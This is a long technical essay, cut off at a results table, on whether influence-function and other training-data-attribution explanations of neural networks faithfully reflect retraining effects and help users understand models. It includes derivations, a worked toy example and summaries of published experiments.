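# Are influence-based explanations of black-box models faithful, and do they help people?

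## What an influence-based explanation claims

An influence-based explanation accounts for a machine-learning model's output by showing a person the training examples estimated to have affected that output most. It is one kind of example-based explanation, a class that includes any explanation made of examples, however they were chosen. Influence-based explanations are most appealing for black-box models, such as deep neural networks, whose internal numbers mean little to people. People can't work out from those numbers why a network labelled a photograph as it did, but they can at least ask which photographs in its known training set mattered for the label.

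Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) give a typical example in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They then took a new photograph of a cat that the classifier labelled correctly, and displayed the five training images that counted most in favour of the correct label and the five that counted most against it. The first five were mostly cats and the second five mostly dogs. They got the same pattern with two other methods, but thought the cats and dogs from their own method looked more consistent in type.

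The three methods compute different quantities, but most people would probably accept one of these rows of cats as an explanation of "cat" whichever method produced it. An evaluation therefore has to test separately whether the scores match what training on those images did to the classifier, and whether seeing the five cats helps a person understand, predict or correct the classifier better.

### The influence function

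The best-known way to get the scores is a formula called the influence function, which uses the loss, its gradient and its Hessian. The loss measures how badly the model does on one example at its current parameters, the numbers set by training. It is close to zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. Training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss over the training set small. The gradient lists, for each parameter, how steeply the loss rises when that parameter goes up a little, so a small step against the gradient lowers the loss. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and it describes how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. When the loss forms a wide, flat valley, a sideways push moves its lowest point much farther than when the valley is steep and narrow.

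The obvious way to measure the effect of a training example is leave-one-out retraining, which means training the model again without that example and seeing what changes. For CIFAR-10, that takes 50,000 training runs, one per training image. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) uses a technique from statistics to estimate the effect without retraining. It uses calculus to work out what would happen if one example counted very slightly more than the others, then extrapolates to the case where that example does not count at all.

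Their derivation is short. Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z at parameters θ, R(θ) for the average loss over the n training examples, and θ₀ for the parameters that minimise R. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises R(θ) + ε L(z, θ). The lowest point shifts from θ₀ to θ₀ + Δ. At a lowest point the gradient is zero, so

∇R(θ₀ + Δ) + ε ∇L(z, θ₀ + Δ) = 0.

When ε is small, Δ is small too, and ∇R(θ₀ + Δ) is roughly ∇R(θ₀) + HΔ, where H is the Hessian of R. The term ∇R(θ₀) vanishes because θ₀ was already a minimum. Dropping whatever contains ε multiplied by Δ leaves HΔ + ε ∇L(z, θ₀) ≈ 0, and therefore

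Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

The example pulls the parameters in the direction that lowers its own loss, and the inverse Hessian turns the pull into a distance. Since each example has weight 1/n in the average, deleting z amounts to setting ε = −1/n. What remains is to carry the shift over to the test example, the input whose output is in question. Call it t. Multiplying the shift by the gradient of the loss on t gives

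change in L(t) when z is deleted ≈ (1/n) ∇L(t, θ₀)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀).

If this number is positive, the model would do worse on t without z, and z is a supporting example; if it is negative, z is an opposing example. Koh and Liang call these helpful and harmful examples, while Garima and colleagues call them proponents and opponents. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the average loss curves upwards in every direction from it. Neural networks routinely violate both assumptions.

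The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter, so computing it in full is impractical for a large network. Koh and Liang instead use an iterative method to estimate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient once, then take the dot product of the result with each training gradient.

The formula does more than find similar examples, because two parts of it have no counterpart in a similarity score. First, an example gets more influence if the model still has a high loss on it, so outliers can dominate. Second, the inverse Hessian gives an example more influence if moving the model's parameters in the direction that fits it better would barely raise the loss on the other training examples. Koh and Liang tested the difference on a simple classifier that separates handwritten 1s from handwritten 7s. When they left the Hessian out, every training 7 counted as helpful for a test 7 and every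 1 as harmful, but when they included it, many of the 7s counted as harmful.

The idea is much older than its use on neural networks. Hampel (1974), in *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation*, studied what is essentially the first derivative of a statistical estimator to see how well the estimator withstands small changes in the data. From the late 1970s, the statistician R. Dennis Cook and others developed ways to find the data points on which a fitted regression depends. The data sets were tiny by present standards. Koh and Liang mention one from 1980 with 24 data points and 10 parameters. Cook (1986) had doubts about basing such diagnostics on the influence curve, which in that setting "may be more of a hindrance than a help". These statisticians mostly wanted to know whether a conclusion depended on one odd observation. Showing the observation to a user as the reason for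 an output is a later and more ambitious use.

### Four numbers

A simple example shows what the formula gets right. Suppose a model has one parameter θ, its training set is 1, 1, 1 and 5, and the loss is half the squared error, L(z, θ) = ½(θ − z)². The best θ is the mean, 2. The gradient for a number z is θ − z, and the Hessian is 1.

Removing the 5 lowers the mean from 2 to 1. The gradient for the 5 was 2 − 5 = −3, so the formula gives a shift of ¼ × (−3) = −0.75 and a new estimate of 1.25. The estimated shift is in the right direction but too small.

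If the test example has the value 1, the model's loss on it starts at ½(2 − 1)² = 0.5. After the real deletion, the model predicts exactly 1, so the loss falls by 0.5 to zero. The test gradient is 2 − 1 = 1, so the formula predicts that the loss will fall by 0.75 to −0.25, which is impossible because a squared error can't be negative.

| Number deleted | True new estimate | Estimate by formula | True change in test loss | Change by formula |
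|---|---|---|---|---|
| the 5 | 1 | 1.25 | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| one of the 1s | 2.33 | 2.25 | +0.39 | +0.25 |

The formula moves the parameter too little because its Hessian still includes the removed number. It then assumes the test loss changes in a straight line, although the loss flattens near its minimum. The straight-line assumption causes most of the error, since putting 1.25 into the actual loss gives a fall of about 0.47, close to the truth. To correct the parameter shift, *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) uses a version of the formula for logistic regression that divides by one minus the example's own share in the fit. Here that share is a quarter, so dividing the formula's shift of 0.75 by 0.75 gives the exact shift, 1.

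The scores in the table have the correct signs, since the 5 opposes the test value and the 1s support it, and they correctly rank the 5 first. But their relative sizes are wrong. By the formula, the 5 matters three times as much as one of the 1s, when it actually matters about 1.3 times as much. With 50,000 numbers instead of four, and none of them extreme, both errors would almost disappear. However, this example is also the easiest case for the formula, with one parameter, an exact minimum and a perfectly bowl-shaped loss.

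### Other ways to choose the examples

Training data attribution is the general name for methods that score training examples by their effect on a model's behaviour, and influence functions are only one of them. The main alternatives differ in what they compute:

- TracIn, the method of Garima and colleagues, follows the training run itself. Each time training uses an example, the resulting step also changes the loss on the test example a little, by roughly the step size times the dot product of the two gradients. TracIn adds up these products over a few saved checkpoints and needs no Hessian, though *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), an overview of interpretability research, notes that relying on selected checkpoints may cost accuracy.
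- Representer points, which Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, split the model's score for a class into one term per training example. Each term is a weight times the similarity of the two examples in the network's last layer. The method explains the score and not the loss, and *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, counts its restriction to that last layer as a drawback.
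- Datamodels come from actual retraining. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, trained 300,000 models on random halves of CIFAR-10 and fitted a linear rule that predicts the output on a test image from which training images were present.
- TRAK, from Park and colleagues, approximates the network by a much simpler model, close to a logistic regression on compressed gradients. It then applies the corrected deletion formula to that, with only a handful of trained networks.
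- A nearest-neighbour explanation shows the training examples most similar to the test example, usually in the network's internal representation, and estimates no effect at all.

These methods can disagree even when none of them is wrong. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022), another survey, points out that TracIn holds the training set fixed and tracks changes over training time, whereas earlier estimators defined influence by changes to the training set. If the training set contains a hundred copies of one photograph, deleting one copy probably changes nothing, so each copy's leave-one-out score is close to zero, even though the copies together may have determined the output. Garima and colleagues regard this as a reason to prefer TracIn, which credits every copy for the training steps it caused. That seems right if the user wants to know how the model came to behave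 as it does, but a user who is considering deleting one photograph needs the leave-one-out score, which accounts for the remaining copies.

Ilyas and colleagues state that their datamodel scores describe the whole class of models that a training procedure tends to produce. Training a network twice on the same data, with different random starting points, can produce two networks that behave differently on a given input. A datamodel score can therefore be very accurate about the procedure and still miss a quirk of the one network whose output the user is looking at.

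### Faithful, plausible, and good for prediction

The standard terms for judging explanations come largely from work on other kinds of explanation, especially heat maps that mark the important words or pixels of an input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate two properties that researchers often conflate. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the process that produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. They worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but false explanation.

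Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that experiments with human subjects cannot measure an explanation's faithfulness by asking people's opinion of it, because people who knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Better performance at a task does not show that an explanation is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its output.

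A third property, simulatability, is how well a person can predict the model's outputs on new inputs after seeing explanations. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) calls the test for this forward simulation. A person gets an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is correct. In a harder variant, the person also sees the output and must say what would need to change for the model to give a different one. Both tests measure how well the person understands the model, so knowing the correct answer earns no credit when the model is wrong.

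Faithfulness has a more concrete meaning for a list of training examples than for most explanations. The scores imply that the model would have come out differently without these examples, and retraining can check that. It is still unsettled whether to compare the scores with retraining after one deletion or many, and with one run or an average over runs. Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that faithfulness should be a matter of degree, because every explanation simplifies and a determined critic will always find a counterexample. The four-number case supports their argument, since "unfaithful" is a poor description of a formula that gets the signs and order right but the sizes wrong.

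*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a report from the developer Guide Labs, tries to make the definition stricter by tying faithfulness to a stated set of interventions and a stated tolerance. It sets two conditions. Agreement requires the scores to predict the observed effect of each intervention to within that tolerance. Validity requires the interventions to put the model in states that its training prepared it for. Blanking out a word fails the validity test if the model was never trained on blanks, because its output may then only reflect the unfamiliar input. Validity was written with changes to inputs and internal concepts in mind and does not carry over neatly to deleting training data, but agreement does. The formula's answer for the deleted 5 meets the agreement condition at a tolerance of 0.25 and fails at anything tighter.

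Even under a stricter definition, however, evaluations of faithfulness can disagree. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, took three published criteria and proved that any two of them can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. One criterion keeps only the words that the explanation marks as important and checks whether the prediction still holds. Another deletes those words and checks whether the prediction no longer holds. The third compares predicted with actual changes in the model's score when the input is altered slightly. They conclude that "accurately reflects the model" leaves choices open, and that the use of the explanation has to justify those choices. They showed this for feature attributions, which score parts of the input, and for selected passages of text. They excluded evaluations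 that retrain the model, so the result does not directly apply to lists of training examples. The same problem probably arises there too, because the methods above define influence so differently.

### Three things a reader may take from the list

The person looking at the five cats could form at least three beliefs from the caption, which says that these images influenced the output most.

One belief is that these images changed the output, and that the classifier would have been less sure of "cat", or wrong, if they had been missing from training. Of the three beliefs, this is the only one about what an influence score estimates. It is a claim about training runs that mostly never took place. Nothing visible in the five photographs is evidence for or against it, so the user has to rely on the method.

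Another claim is that these images resemble the input. The user can check this at a glance, and it is probably the main reason the list seems plausible. But influential images need not resemble the input. Koh and Liang compared two classifiers that had learned to tell dogs from fish. In a support vector machine that compared images pixel by pixel, influence fell with distance, so the influential images were also the nearest ones. In a neural network the link was much weaker, and some of the training images that most helped it recognise a fish were photographs of dogs. An accurate list for that network might well look wrong to a user. Park and colleagues make the same point about images in general, that how alike two pictures look is an incomplete guide to how much training on one affects what the model does with the other.

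Some systems select training examples for their similarity to the case being explained, not for their influence on the model. Madsen and colleagues describe a language model that can retrieve training text similar to its output, and they label this feature "similarity not causation". *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023) also treats similar and influential examples as separate kinds of explanation, with different meanings for the user. A person who sees only the examples cannot tell which kind they are.

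The most ambitious belief is that the images show the model's rule, the feature or pattern it uses. People who debug models usually want to find this rule. Yeh and colleagues describe a model that mistook an antelope for a deer. Among the training images that counted most against the correct label, they found many in which an antelope appeared beside another animal and the label named the other animal. They concluded that such images had taught the model to discount small antelopes next to larger objects. This is a sensible guess, and it could be tested by relabeling the images and retraining the model. But they reached it by looking for what the images had in common. The scores apply to whole images and don't show which part of an image mattered.

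The guess can be wrong even when every score is exact. In a simple case from Poché and colleagues, the examples shown are all red and all round, and a person may settle on colour while the model uses shape. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a case with more at stake. An engineer receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays and does not know that it relies on a hospital tag printed on the film. The tag is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with the disease. Suppose the engineer asks for the five most influential training images and gets five arthritic knees, each with the tag in the corner. All five may have shaped the output, and all resemble the input, but an engineer who looks at the joints will still expect the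 model to work at a hospital that prints no tag.

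## What the mathematics guarantees for neural networks

The derivation of the influence function assumes a finished training run and a strictly convex loss, which curves upwards everywhere and so has a single lowest point. It also assumes that deleting a training example is a small enough change to estimate by linear extrapolation from slightly reducing the example's weight. Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has a strictly convex loss and is easy to train to its minimum, and the formula closely matches leave-one-out retraining for this model.

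Many parameter settings of a neural network fit the training data about equally well. Around any one of them, the loss is almost flat in most directions and curves downwards in some. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, to save computing time or because further training would fit the noise in the data. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) still lists both problems among the reasons influence functions may fail for language models.

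The small-change assumption is safer when one example is removed from a large training set than when a group is removed. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (2019) reports that the predicted effects of removing groups correlated well with the actual effects but consistently underestimated them. It also shows that neither pattern has to hold in general, and leaves open whether they hold for neural networks.

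If the loss is flat in some direction, the Hessian has no inverse, and if the loss curves downwards, the inverse exists but the parameters are not at a minimum. The usual fix is damping, which adds a constant λ to the Hessian's diagonal before inverting it, but this also changes the predicted shift. In the four-number example the Hessian is 1, so setting λ to 1 makes it 2, and the predicted shift after deleting the 5 shrinks from −0.75 to −0.375, further from the true shift of −1.

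Damping shrinks every score by the same factor when a model has one parameter, which preserves the ranking, but it may change the ranking when there are many parameters. In a direction where the loss has curvature h, damping multiplies the predicted shift by h/(h + λ). At λ = 0.001, this removes about 0.1% of the shift in a direction with curvature 1 and 99% in a direction with curvature 0.00001. A training example that affects the test example mainly through low-curvature directions can therefore rank lower because of λ, a constant chosen to make the inversion work.

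### Five sources of disagreement

After other researchers had called influence functions in deep networks "fragile", Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) investigated why the formula and retraining give different results in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*. They moved from ordinary retraining to the formula through a series of procedures, changing one thing at each step.

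The warm-start gap comes from where retraining begins. Ordinary leave-one-out retraining starts from the untrained network, which Bae and colleagues call a cold start. The formula applies only near the parameters the network already has, so its natural counterpart is a warm start, where training continues from those parameters without the example. Both reach the same point if the loss has only one lowest point, but a neural network's loss has many, and the one that training finds depends on where it starts.

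The proximity gap comes from damping. Adding λ to the Hessian is equivalent to adding (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖² to the loss, which penalises moving away from the present parameters. In the four-number example, retraining without the 5 under this penalty means minimising ⅜(θ − 1)² + ½(θ − 2)². The minimum is at about 1.57, a shift of −0.43. The damped formula gives a shift of −0.375, while retraining without the penalty gives −1. Nearly all of the formula's shortfall therefore comes from the penalty rather than the straight-line approximation.

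Stopping training early produces the non-convergence gap. Suppose training on the four numbers stopped when the estimate was 3, on its way down to 2. Continuing without the 5 would bring the estimate to 1, a shift of −2. But continuing with all four numbers would have brought it to 2, so half of the shift comes from the extra training rather than from removing the 5. Bae and colleagues consider the effect of longer training a nuisance, and think influence functions are arguably more useful than retraining to the extent that they leave it out.

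The remaining errors are linearization error, which comes from extrapolating in a straight line, and solver error, which comes from using an iterative method instead of inverting the Hessian exactly.

Bae and colleagues deliberately distinguish a "gap" from an "error". A gap is the difference between the correct results of two different experiments. Training from scratch without an example, continuing training without it, and continuing training without it under a penalty are three such experiments. An error is the difference between the calculated result and the correct result of the same experiment. Linearization and the solver introduce errors.

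### The proximal Bregman response function

To close the non-convergence gap, Bae and colleagues replaced the training loss with one that the present parameters already minimise. The outcome is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the effect of removing an example while the model is held close to its present parameters and predictions. Write f(x, θ) for the model's output on input x, and ℓᵢ(y) for the loss of output y against the label of training example i. The PBRF for deleting z is the θ that minimises

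(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θ₀)) − (1/n) L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ₀‖²,

where

Dᵢ(y, y₀) = ℓᵢ(y) − ℓᵢ(y₀) − ∇ℓᵢ(y₀)ᵀ(y − y₀).

D is a Bregman divergence, a measure of how far the new output y has moved from the old output y₀. It is zero when y = y₀ and, for the usual losses, never negative. With half the squared error as the loss, D is ½(y − y₀)², so the model's old predictions take the place of the labels in the objective. The middle term pushes the model away from fitting z, and the last term is the damping penalty.

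The four numbers show how far apart these targets can be. The table gives the shift in the estimate after deleting the 5, for a model that finished training at 2 and for one that stopped at 3. Wherever there is damping, λ = 1.

| Procedure | Shift from 2 | Shift from 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Free retraining | −1 | −2 |
| Retraining with the penalty | −0.43 | −0.86 |
| PBRF | −0.43 | −0.29 |
| Damped formula | −0.375 | −0.25 |

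In both columns the formula lies close to the PBRF. From 3, it is a poor guide to either kind of retraining.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) later adopted the PBRF as the quantity its scores approximate, so the PBRF is relevant to large language models as well as small networks.

### What Bae and colleagues measured

They ran the chain on several kinds of model. These were logistic regression on two small classification data sets, Cancer and Diabetes; fully connected networks on two regression tasks (Concrete and Energy) and on a tenth of MNIST (handwritten digits) and of FashionMNIST; an autoencoder, which compresses digits and reconstructs them; four convolutional networks, which are image classifiers, on MNIST and CIFAR-10; and a two-layer transformer language model. For each model they deleted 20 random training examples, one at a time,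 and measured how far the outputs on the training set moved from one link of the chain to the next. A selection of their results:

| Model and data | Warm-start gap | Proximity gap | Non-convergence gap | Linearization error | Solver error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Cancer | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Fully connected, Concrete | 0.079 | 0.002 | 0.082 | 0.000 | 0.001 |
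| Fully connected, FashionMNIST | 2.968 | 0.385 | 0.408 | 0.000 | 0.007 |
| Autoencoder, MNIST | 20.743 | 14.330 | 11.409 | 0.000 | 0.307 |
| ResNet-20, MNIST | 4.433 | 4.061 | 4.940 | 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Transformer, Penn Treebank | 57.926 | 30.756 | 61.675 | 5.002 | 3.316 |

The outputs have different scales, so values can only be compared within a row. In nearly every row, the gaps are much larger than the errors. The difference is less clear for the transformer, whose linearization error is about a sixth of its smallest gap.

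These are distances between whole sets of outputs, but users of influence scores care more about which examples rank highest. For five networks trained on MNIST, Bae and colleagues therefore used rank correlation to compare the predicted change in test loss with the change under each procedure. Rank correlation is 1 when two lists have the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. It was between −0.08 and 0.12 for cold-start retraining, between −0.51 and 0.58 for warm-start retraining, and between 0.52 and 0.99 for the PBRF.

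Each of these correlations is based on only 20 deletions, so anything below about 0.45 could easily be chance. The cold-start results are therefore what we would expect if the scores had no relation to retraining, although so small a sample could miss a weak relation. The agreement with the PBRF is real for all five networks but varies in strength. The 0.52 correlation was for LeNet, a small convolutional network, even though its linearization and solver errors on MNIST were only 0.000 and 0.001. Presumably deleting one digit has so little effect that even a tiny error can scramble the ranking.

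In a further experiment in their appendix, they continued training twice from the current parameters, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. This cancels the effect of longer training without any penalty or special objective. Across four data sets, the Pearson correlation with the influence scores was between 0.52 and 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for plain warm-start retraining and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. So a good part of the mismatch with warm-start retraining came from the effect of longer training, as they had described.

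On MNIST, stronger weight decay, a penalty on large parameters during training, reduced the overall discrepancy. Deleting a larger share of the data sharply raised the linearization error and also widened the warm-start gap. More damping lowered both the linearization error and the solver error but widened the proximity gap, so tuning the damping for closer agreement with the PBRF tends to move the PBRF away from retraining.

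### How long the predictions hold

The PBRF describes where the parameters settle, with no reference to how long training goes on. Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, looked at what happens step by step after a change to the data. They examined five problematic assumptions and concluded that four of them can be repaired:

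- Convexity is not necessary. If the Hessian is invertible at a minimum θ₀, they prove, the slightly changed loss has a minimum nearby and the formula gives the direction to it. Nothing guarantees that retraining would arrive at that minimum, however.
- The Hessian is usually not safely invertible. In their experiments with ResNet, an image classifier, the most negative curvature was about −5, while regularisation was of the order of 0.0001. Their repair keeps only the directions with the strongest curvature and freezes the rest.
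- The Hessian-based formula ignores the path that training took. TracIn was designed to follow it.
- TracIn in turn adds up the training steps as if their order made no difference, although a change at one step alters the gradients at all later ones. Schioppa and colleagues derive the missing term.

They could not repair the assumption that the change in the parameters stays proportional to the change in the data. The missing term in TracIn helps explain why. Suppose a change to the data has displaced the parameters slightly in a direction with curvature h. Each later training step multiplies the displacement by roughly 1 − ηh, where η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The displacement shrinks if h is positive and grows if h is negative. With η = 0.01 and a constant curvature of −5, the factor is 1.05 per step, which makes the displacement about 130 times larger after 100 steps.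 Real curvature changes during training, so this is only an illustration.

Their general result is an upper bound. If S is the sum of the learning rates over all steps, the distance between the original and the changed run is at most

C ε S (1 + e^(2AS)),

where C reflects how strongly the change alters the gradients and A how quickly the loss and its gradient can vary. An exponential upper bound can be far too pessimistic, so they checked it. They took partly trained models, gave 16 training examples extra weight and trained on, keeping the order of the data and all other random choices the same. The models were a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and BERT, a pretrained language model that they had adapted to classify the sentiment of sentences. In both, the distance did grow exponentially.

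Schioppa and colleagues then tested the scores directly on 32 training examples and 16 test examples. They reduced the weight of one training example at a time, continued training, and at every step correlated the changes in test loss with the scores from the starting point. For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and stayed around zero. For ResNet, it fell more slowly but was never high, and the correlation for TracIn peaked at about 0.3. They conclude that retraining from scratch is the wrong test for influence functions, which can at most predict the effect of a limited number of further training steps.

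Results can also depend on numerical details that few users would think to check, such as the choice of solver. In these experiments, the standard solver, conjugate gradient, gave Hessian-based scores with no predictive power because it assumes that the loss curves upwards. A related solver without this assumption gave scores with some predictive power.

Two later papers suggest that the time limit depends on how the model was trained. *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (Deng, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the scores from methods that follow the whole training run with the effect of leaving an example out of one training step and replaying everything else. Most such methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers mostly use the AdamW optimiser, which also keeps running averages of past gradients. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation for a convolutional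 network on MNIST from 0.12 to 0.51 at a learning rate of 0.0001. The corrected scores reached a correlation of 0.79 at a learning rate of 0.00001, but only 0.09 at 0.001. The error also grew with the number of training steps remaining, which fits the account of Schioppa and colleagues.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) proves a more encouraging theorem. It differentiates through the entire training run to find how the final parameters respond to a small change in one example's weight. As training goes on, this response converges to the influence function plus a component in perfectly flat directions. The proof doesn't require convexity, but it does require the learning rate to shrink towards zero at a suitable pace, training to settle quickly into a local minimum, and the example's gradient to have no component along the flat directions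 there. In a small regression task, the correlation between the response and the influence function reached about 90% late in training.

This probably doesn't contradict Schioppa and colleagues, though it appears to. At a true local minimum, no direction curves downwards, so small displacements die out or stay the same size. Schioppa and colleagues continued training from intermediate checkpoints, and their BERT had a learning rate that never decayed. A developer could measure which situation a given production model is closer to, but an outside user generally could not.

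Schioppa and colleagues still defend one use of influence estimates: correcting individual mistakes. When a model gets a test example wrong, they find the 50 training examples that most supported the wrong output, change their labels to the test example's correct label, and train for at most 50 more steps. Alternatively, they train further on the 50 examples that most opposed the output. With BERT, both methods clearly beat a baseline that relabelled random training examples of the wrongly predicted class. On CIFAR-10, relabelling the supporting examples raised the success rate by only 2% on average and took 6% fewer steps. Training on the opposing examples didn't work there, because only 54% of them had the test example's correct label.

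These results show that the scores can identify examples that are effective for changing an output, but not that the 50 examples caused the original mistake. Training on relabelled examples would change the output whether or not those examples had caused the mistake.

### Does accuracy about the PBRF make an explanation faithful?

Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions in neural networks give "accurate answers to a different question". Even if they are right, this leaves open whether an explanation is faithful when a user reads the caption under five influential photographs as "without this image, the classifier would have answered differently".

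There is a decent case that the PBRF is a reasonable stand-in. Any statement about what would have happened holds some things fixed, and a user who asks about an output is asking about the network in front of them. Retraining from scratch produces another network, which may differ for reasons that have little to do with the photograph. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes an example's contribution to a model, which retraining measures, from the finished model's sensitivity to the example, which further training with and without it can measure. Someone who downloads a finished model and cannot repeat its training can only study sensitivity. The two-way comparison of Bae and colleagues also supports using the PBRF, because its results agreed moderately to strongly with the scores even though it involved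 no artificial penalty.

Defenders can also question the evidence from retraining. Mlodozeniec and colleagues argue that leave-one-out retraining is "not broken, just noisy", because removing one example changes the distribution of likely models so little that randomness in a single run hides the effect. A near-zero correlation with one retrained network is then compatible with scores that correctly predict the average over many. Some uses of influence scores also don't depend on retraining. Bae and colleagues gave random labels to 10% of their MNIST training examples, ranked all the examples by each one's influence on its own loss, and found over 80% of the mislabelled ones by inspecting the top 20%.

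The case for answering no is that "without this image" refers to a training run that never contained it, and in that comparison the scores of Bae and colleagues showed no clear relation to the outcome. The PBRF leaves out any effect the image had on which solution training reached. It also penalises changes to the other predictions, but a reader who imagines the image gone has no reason to hold those predictions fixed.

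The damping makes this worse, because nothing about the photograph or the classifier determines its value. If the damping is raised from 1 to 9 in the four-number example, the formula predicts a shift of −0.075 and the PBRF gives −0.077. The two agree almost perfectly, but both are less than a tenth of the actual shift from deleting the 5. High agreement with the PBRF therefore can't establish faithfulness by itself. Wei and colleagues make the related complaint that the PBRF's objective was tailored to be close to influence functions.

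Their own, more generic test was harder to pass. They continued training the final model with and without each example, averaged the results over 100 random orderings of the data, and compared the differences with the scores. Simple products of gradients matched the differences well at first, but less well as training continued. Influence functions were steadier but never matched as well as the gradient products did at their best. All the methods did much worse on CIFAR-10 and the sentiment data than on tables of numbers. So interpreting the scores as measures of sensitivity rather than contribution only partly justifies them.

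Whichever target is chosen, an influence score is a predicted change in loss, and the loss can rise or fall without changing the label. If a classifier trained on 50,000 images confidently labels a new image "cat", deleting any one training image will usually leave that label unchanged. Even an exact score would therefore not establish that the model would have given a different label without a particular training image.

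The scores therefore don't support that caption unless someone has done the retraining. They can support a narrower one: "If this network were pushed slightly away from fitting this image, with its parameters and other predictions held nearly in place, its loss on your photograph would rise by about this much." A developer who plans a small correction might find that useful, but it wouldn't tell someone where the output came from, because it describes the network's next few training steps rather than its past training.

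## Retraining tests on classifiers and other small models

Leave-one-out retraining tests influence scores directly. A single comparison means little, so researchers remove many training examples one at a time, retrain the model after each removal, and correlate the actual changes in test loss with the predicted ones. Some report the rank correlation and others the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the predicted and actual changes lie on a rising straight line.

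The result depends on whether retraining starts from scratch or from the trained parameters, which test examples the researchers pick, and which training examples they remove. Removing every training example in turn is practical only if the data set is tiny. Most researchers remove the examples with the highest scores. This suits an explanation that shows only the top five, but it can't reveal an example that had a large effect and received a low score.

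More recent tests often use the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which removes random groups instead of single examples. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate it in four steps:

1. Draw many random subsets of the training set, each leaving out the same share of the examples, such as 1%.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its loss on the test example.
3. Predict the same losses from the scores. For most methods, this means adding up the predicted changes for all the examples left out.
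4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses, then average it over the test examples.

If S₁, …, Sₘ are the subsets, f(Sᵢ) is the actual loss after training on Sᵢ, f̂(Sᵢ) is the predicted loss and ρ is the rank correlation, then for one test example

LDS = ρ( [f̂(S₁), …, f̂(Sₘ)], [f(S₁), …, f(Sₘ)] ).

A method can have a perfect LDS even when its estimates are imperfect. In the four-number example, if the subsets are the four ways of leaving out one number, the influence function has an LDS of 1 although the sizes of its estimates are wrong.

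The LDS is also only indirect evidence about a short list. A random 1% of CIFAR-10 is 500 images, which has about a 5% chance of including any of a given list's top five. Unless those five have far larger effects than the rest, the LDS mostly measures how well the method estimates the effects of the other 49,995.

### From MNIST to ImageNet

Koh and Liang ran the best-known early test in 2017, using a handwritten digit from MNIST that their model had misclassified. They first used logistic regression, removing the 500 training images with the largest influence scores one at a time, and the predicted changes closely matched the actual ones. They then tried a convolutional network with only 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of the data. The network had not converged after 500,000 training steps, so they added damping. They also retrained it from its existing parameters rather than from scratch.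 The Pearson correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 for the 100 most influential images.

That was still one of the few successful tests on a neural network when Basu, Pope and Feizi tried larger networks in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020). They began with Iris, a classic data set of measurements from 150 flowers, because a network for it is small enough to compute the Hessian exactly, so inexact Hessians can't explain the results. They took the test flower with the highest loss and compared the predicted and actual changes in its loss for the most influential sixth of the training flowers. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.508 without it. Widening the hidden layer from 8 to 50 units lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56. Adding layers also lowered the correlation and increased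 the curvature of the loss, which may have made straight-line extrapolation less accurate.

For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they tested each network on two images: the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. They removed each of the 40 most influential training images in turn and retrained from the existing parameters for 6% of the original number of steps. These are some of the rank correlations for networks trained with weight decay, from the smallest network to the deepest:

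| Network | MNIST, highest loss | MNIST, median loss | CIFAR-10, highest loss | CIFAR-10, median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 0.87 | 0.82 | – | – |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
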